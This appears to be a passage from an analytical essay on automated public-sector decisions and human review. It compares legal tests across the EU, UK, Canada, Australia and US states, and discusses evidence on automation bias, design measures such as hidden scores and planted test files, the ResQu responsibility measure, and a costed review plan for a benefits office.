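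In 2020, the District Court of The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to flag people at higher risk of benefit fraud and other offences. The court objected that the state had kept the risk model and indicators secret, so it could not check how a person came to be flagged. It held that the legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, but did not decide whether a SyRI flag was an automated decision under the GDPR. A court can therefore object to how a system is configured without first deciding whether a human reviewer did enough.

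### Assessment and disclosure in Canada and Australia

Canada's federal directive on automated decision-making covers systems that make or assist decisions about the public. Before using one, a department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment, which is a questionnaire about the system, its data and its likely effects. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels, and the department publishes the result. The department must also test the data for unintended bias.

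The software may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels. The benefits office's one-minute reviewer would arguably satisfy the wording of that rule, because she is a person and her confirmation is final. The office might not need her if it described a six-week stop as a moderate and reversible effect. A tenant who falls behind on her rent might disagree with that description, but the department's answer is the one recorded, because the department fills in the questionnaire.

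From 10 December 2026, Australia will require organisations covered by its Privacy Act to disclose their automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies if a computer program uses personal information to make, or substantially and directly inform, a decision that could significantly affect someone. A spreadsheet with formulas can count as a computer program. The policy must describe the kinds of information and decisions involved, and distinguish decisions made solely by a program from those a program informs, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026).

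An Australian office would have to disclose its model whether or not a person spent a minute reviewing each case. The review would affect only whether the office described the model as making decisions or informing them. Disclosure alone doesn't improve the model, but applicants who don't know a model exists are unlikely to ask about it.

Australia's government agencies have been slow to publish such information, even though the Robodebt inquiry recommended that they explain their automated decisions in plain language. In October 2025, the country's information regulator checked the websites of 23 agencies that the law authorised to automate decisions. Only 17% disclosed that they automated decisions in the information they must publish about their operations, according to another law-firm article on Mondaq. A further 39% mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they used them,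 and none had published a policy on the subject. Some agencies may not have used this power, so the figures do not show that all the others were concealing automated decisions.

### How much the law asks of each person

The table applies the main rules to the one-minute reviewer, assuming in each case that the office or business falls within the law's scope.

| Rule | Test of human involvement | Likely result for the one-minute reviewer |
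|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decision not "based solely on automated processing" | Her review doesn't count; the decision needs an exception |
| UK Act of 2025 | "Meaningful human involvement" | Her review doesn't count; the decision is often allowed with safeguards |
| Italy, Article 41 | A person decides effectively and independently | A dismissal she approves is void |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Overseer can understand, question and reverse the output, and has support | The office has failed to support her |
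| California | Reviewer understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and can change the decision | She fails, so the business must meet the rules for automated decisions |
| Colorado | Scope depends on whether the output materially influences the decision | The system is covered, whether or not she reviews properly |
| Canada, two higher impact levels | A person makes the final decision | She arguably passes |
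| Australia | None; the program makes the decision or substantially and directly informs it | The organisation must disclose its use |

The rules are generally more specific about the reviewer than about the people who configured the system. A court could apply California's test by asking what the reviewer saw, whether she understood it and whether she could have rejected the system's output. None of these laws contains a comparable test of whether "owed more than 2,000 euros" is an acceptable target, or whether three years of records are enough. The AI Act regulates such choices the most, but mostly by requiring providers to examine and document them.

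Legislators have good reason not to set the target in law, because they cannot know which one suits every office and a fixed target would prevent a city from changing its aims. A duty to give reasons leaves the choice to people who know the work and lets others challenge them. How well this works depends on who reads the reasons. Under the AI Act, the detailed documentation is for the authorities, which may never ask to see it, while the cleaner gets at most an explanation of the decision about her.

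Article 22 and the California rules also treat human review as an alternative to regulating the automated decision. Suppose the office gives the reviewer the whole file, a telephone and twenty minutes for each flag. The reviews would take about 333 hours a year, and she could now help people like the cleaner. Article 22 would probably no longer apply. But if the analyst trained the model to predict "was investigated", the added review would not improve that target or give the analyst any new duty to defend it.

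Other rules still apply to the analyst's work. The GDPR requires the office to use only the data it needs and to keep that data accurate. The office must also assess the risks of any systematic and extensive profiling that leads to decisions with legal effects, even if a person makes those decisions. Discrimination law applies too, though an applicant would first need evidence that the model treats her group worse.

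People whom a model passes over may find these rights the hardest to use. A sick patient whom the cost-predicting health algorithm scores too low may receive no letter, meet no reviewer and have no reason to ask how its target was chosen.

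## Making human review effective

Many laws that restrict automated decisions let an organisation use a model as long as a person makes or checks the final decision. Green argues that most people can't provide the oversight these rules assume. Of the 41 policy documents he surveyed, 20 restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human input. The documents rarely cite evidence that human oversight works.

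The evidence Green collects mostly suggests that human review is not effective. When police in London checked matches from a live facial recognition system, they judged about three times as many to be correct as actually were. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, and explanations can make people trust wrong advice more. In experiments with judges, law students and members of the public, risk scores led people to give more weight to risk and less to the other factors they were supposed to consider. An agency therefore can't count on reviewers to account for what its model leaves out. Green thinks the task itself is partly to blame, since an agency that adopts a model because it predicts better than the staff then asks the same staff to spot the model's bad predictions.

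He also argues that weak review makes a bad system easier to defend. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics objected. In the *Loomis* case, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to see risk scores when sentencing, and upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Showing judges a score serves no purpose if it must not change any sentence.

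Green wants an agency to justify a system before adopting it. The agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable at all, then how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency can rely mostly on the algorithm. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is poor, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should also decide alone unless tests show that the algorithm improves their decisions. The agency would run those tests in a laboratory, first with members of the public and then with its own staff, and would keep monitoring the system after launch. It would publish its justification, and a body such as the city council could reject the system. Green bases the proposal on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires council approval for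 surveillance technology.

One objection to Green's argument is that much of his evidence comes from people who had little information beyond what the algorithm used, unlike a reviewer who can telephone the cleaner's employer. Green accepts that staff in Allegheny County overrode many wrong scores, and calls it an open question how far better design could help. Another objection is that he puts the burden of proof on the new system, while caseworkers never had to pass a similar test, including those in Amsterdam, whom the city found to be biased. He replies that rejecting an algorithm need not mean keeping things as they are. But improving review doesn't answer his objection to systems that would be unjust even if they were accurate, and might only make those systems harder to oppose.

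### Designs that reduce deference

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, cite four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and others. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when she should, control over her own conduct (she can't be exhausted, for example), and the motivation to do the job properly. The benefits office reviewer who has one minute per case certainly has the power to intervene, but may lack the other three.

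The office could make her record a decision before she sees the score. Researchers call designs that interrupt automatic acceptance "cognitive forcing functions". In single decisions they have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations, according to *AI Watchdog* (2026). But three such designs failed in a study of 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among participants who did not enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also notes that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. Staff who dislike a screen will probably find a way around it, for example by typing "investigate" every time to reach the score.

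Hiding the score is also not enough if the reviewer receives only flagged files, because she knows that every file was flagged. The office could mix 200 unflagged files with the 1,000 flagged ones. She could still guess "flagged" every time and be right five times in six, but she would have to examine the files to do better.

*AI Watchdog* reports that, across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. For example, a reviewer given only the note "irregular earnings" still has to do all the checking, but a link to the three payslips behind the note would save her some of that work.

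A second measure is to plant files whose correct answer the office already knows. A supervisor might take an old case, change the details, and include a letter that explains the irregular earnings. The evidence has to be in the file because reviewers can't call an invented employer to check. If the reviewers together catch 40 of 50 planted mistakes, their true detection rate is probably between about 67% and 89%. The supervisor should plant several kinds of mistake, because people who are good at catching one kind can be poor at catching another. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment, for example, were much better at spotting mistyped digits than broken reporting rules.

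The office can also show how much a score varies between models. A score of 0.12 already expresses uncertainty about the cleaner, but the reviewer can't see from it that equally accurate models would have scored her anywhere from, say, 0.05 to 0.21. With that range, the reviewer could see that the flag depends on the choice of model. The range wouldn't show whether the cleaner made an error, so it is more useful for deciding where to spend time than for deciding the case.

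### Sending cases where they will do most good

Checking everything equally is a poor use of reviewers' attention. Faas and colleagues gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check 82 AI-graded exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of answer the AI graded badly, or to make sure borderline cases were fair. Because these were design workshops, they show what participants wanted but not which approach catches the most errors.

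Software can do some of this sorting. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, designed a program that gives advice only when it is likely to be worth the reviewer's effort. The program estimates the probability p that she would accept advice contradicting her own view. Let q be the probability that the advice is right, and α the cost of making her think again, measured against the cost of a wrong decision. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula implies that the program should speak up when

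p × (2q − 1) > α

If p is 0.8 and α is 0.2, advice that is 60% likely to be right has an expected benefit of 0.16, so the program withholds it. At 70%, the benefit is 0.32, so the program gives the advice. In tests on five datasets, this program generally did better than similar ones that didn't account for the reviewer's habits, once her effort was counted. However, the reviewers were simulated, and real ones may change their habits when the advice changes.

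The program also withholds advice that the reviewer would probably reject. Suppose she doubts everyone who says a cash deposit came from a mosque collection, and ignores advice to close such files. The program would learn this and stop advising her about those files, which saves her effort but harms the applicants. The office should send those files to a different reviewer.

The reviewer's expertise also matters. Meyer cites research in which people who knew little about a task did worse with an aid than the aid would have done alone, while experts gained little from it. The benefits office might therefore let software handle contradictions in the arithmetic and assign its experienced caseworkers to deposits and irregular earnings, where they can learn something new by telephone.

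### Time and protection for reviewers

A limit on workload works only if the office also decides what happens to the files above the limit. At twenty minutes a file, a reviewer might handle twelve a day alongside other work. If thirty arrive, eighteen wait, and if the office has stopped those applicants' payments, the delay harms them. The office could continue payments until a reviewer has looked at the file, or raise the cut-off so that fewer files go to review. Either way, the office would bear the consequences of having too few staff, instead of the applicants.

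Reviewers also need to know that a reasonable override won't count against them. If ten reviewers share the telephone calls, each will miss about one error on average, so a manager who reprimands people for every miss will reprimand most of a competent team. It would be fairer to judge reviewers on whether they made the call and recorded the answer. The office should also require a short reason both for confirming a flag and for closing one, so that neither choice is easier.

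Protecting reviewers can go too far, because they may have aims of their own. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, describe an employment service that uses an algorithm to recommend training for jobseekers. Managers may want to help a disadvantaged group improve its qualifications, while a local official may give the places to whoever is most likely to find work. Their experiment on a standard dataset found that reviewers could have a large effect on such goals even by changing only a limited number of recommendations. Telling reviewers what the system is for and checking their overrides by group would help.

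### Whether the review is real

Legal requirements for oversight are hard to turn into something an inspector can test, according to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026). The override rate is an obvious but flawed measure, because a good system needs few overrides and a reviewer can raise her rate by overriding the system at random. Green adds that if managers expect staff to override a system often, they should improve it or stop using it.

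Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, instead measure how much of the outcome the software leaves undetermined. Let Y be whether the model flags an application and Z whether the office investigates it. The human share of responsibility is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, it equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 when both outcomes are equally likely. H(Z) is the uncertainty about whether the office will investigate an application picked from all 10,000. H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know whether the model flagged the application. In their framework, only the reviewer can account for that remaining uncertainty.

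If the reviewers confirm every flag, no uncertainty remains about which applications the office investigates, and the result is 0. If they telephone and close 360 files, the office investigates 640 of the 1,000 flagged applications, so the uncertainty about whether it investigates each one is 0.943. There is no uncertainty about the other 9,000, so the average across all 10,000 is 0.094. The office investigates 6.4% of all applications, so H(Z) is 0.343. Dividing 0.094 by 0.343 gives about 0.27.

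| What the reviewers do | Override rate | Human share | Errors missed among flagged files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm all 1,000 flags | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Close 10 at random | 1% | 0.02 | about 3 |
| Close 360 after telephoning | 36% | 0.27 | 10 |
| Close 360 at random | 36% | 0.27 | about 108 |

The office has to include the unflagged applications when it calculates the human share. Y is the same for all 1,000 flagged applications, so it cannot explain any differences in their outcomes. If the office used only those applications, the human share would rise to 1 as soon as reviewers closed a single file.

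The table uses a simplified formula. The general formula replaces Y with everything the software collected and calculated, including the score. If reviewers only moved the cut-off, by closing the 360 files with the lowest scores, the simplified formula would still give 0.27, but the general one would give 0 because the scores alone would determine every outcome.

The measure shows whether people affect the result, but not whether they improve it. A low value can also be sensible. Douer and Meyer applied their model to a hypothetical weapon system with a perfectly rational operator. Her share fell below 20% once the machine was, by a standard metric, more than twice as good as her at telling targets from other objects. It made no difference whether she had to approve each attack or could only veto it, although a veto sounds like much weaker control.

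The office could check whether the overrides are good by investigating 60 of the 360 closed files, chosen at random. It should find about two errors if the reviewers learned something from their calls and about 18 if they closed files blindly, so even a small sample can distinguish between the two.

### Reopening the choices behind the score

Better human review doesn't change the target, the data or the cut-off. For those, the office could start by recording its reasons and the options it rejected. Somebody can check a claim such as "We train on three years because the savings limit changed before then." The reasons should go to people who can act on them. Wisconsin's Supreme Court required each COMPAS score to come with a list of concerns about the tool, but a judge who reads that it may be biased can't retrain it. Green thinks such warnings give judges conflicting guidance.

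Managers also need to see how their choices change who gets flagged. The analyst could train one model on three years of records and another on ten, then list the people whom only one model flags. If 300 of the 1,000 flags depend on the number of years used, the managers have a reason to discuss that choice, and the reviewers know which cases to call about first. The analyst could do the same for two targets or two cut-offs. Managers who see many versions may pick whichever makes the office look best, so they should agree on what counts as better before they see the results.

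An impact assessment can collect this material before the office commits. Several of the policies Green surveyed in 2022 required agencies or suppliers to assess an algorithm's accuracy and fairness in advance, but none required them to test how people would work with it. The office could also include a prediction in its assessment, for example that fewer than 5% of closed files will contain an error. A year later, the council could check the prediction against the sample.

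Affected people can change a system without being able to stop it. Amsterdam's Participation Council got the city to drop some of Smart Check's features, but the pilot ended only when an official stopped it. Affected people have also had mixed results with lawmakers. Before the European Commission published its proposal for the AI Act in 2021, 62 civil society organisations asked for bans on several uses, but the proposal permitted most of those uses as "high-risk". Local campaigns in several American jurisdictions won bans on facial recognition or predictive policing, despite resistance from agencies.

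Applicants at the benefits office could contribute knowledge as well as objections. Someone who has worked for an employer that pays late could have told the analyst why irregular earnings are a poor sign of dishonesty. But the office should consult applicants before it signs a contract, and give their advice to someone who can still reject the system. It should also decide in advance when it would suspend the system. For instance, it might do so if the check of 60 closed files turns up more than eight errors, or if reviewers fall two weeks behind, and it might name the staff who would then choose cases by hand.

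### A plan for 1,000 flags

The hours below are assumptions for a year at the benefits office, with four hours for each investigation.

| Task | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| First look with the score hidden | 1,200 files × 5 minutes | 100 |
| See the score, telephone and decide | 1,000 files × 15 minutes | 250 |
| Prepare and review planted files | 50 files × 35 minutes | 29 |
| Investigate a sample of closed files | 60 files × 4 hours | 240 |
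| Record reasons and compare alternatives | Analyst 60, managers 20 | 80 |
| Meet a group of applicants | 8 paid applicants and 2 staff × 8 hours | 80 |
| Review the year and report to the council | Managers and analyst | 40 |
| Total | | 819 |

The one-minute reviewer needed only 17 hours, but she sent 990 files to investigators, who spent another 3,960 hours on them. Under the plan, the office spends 2,560 hours investigating 640 files outside the sample. The total falls from 3,977 hours to 3,379. The office would miss about five more errors and investigate roughly 285 fewer people who had made none.

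The saving depends on how much reviewers learn from the telephone calls and how long investigations take. If reviewers could close only about 210 files, the plan would take as many hours as the one-minute review. The hours would also be roughly equal if an investigation took two hours instead of four. An office with quick investigations, or with applicants who seldom answer the telephone, would have to pay for careful review out of its budget.
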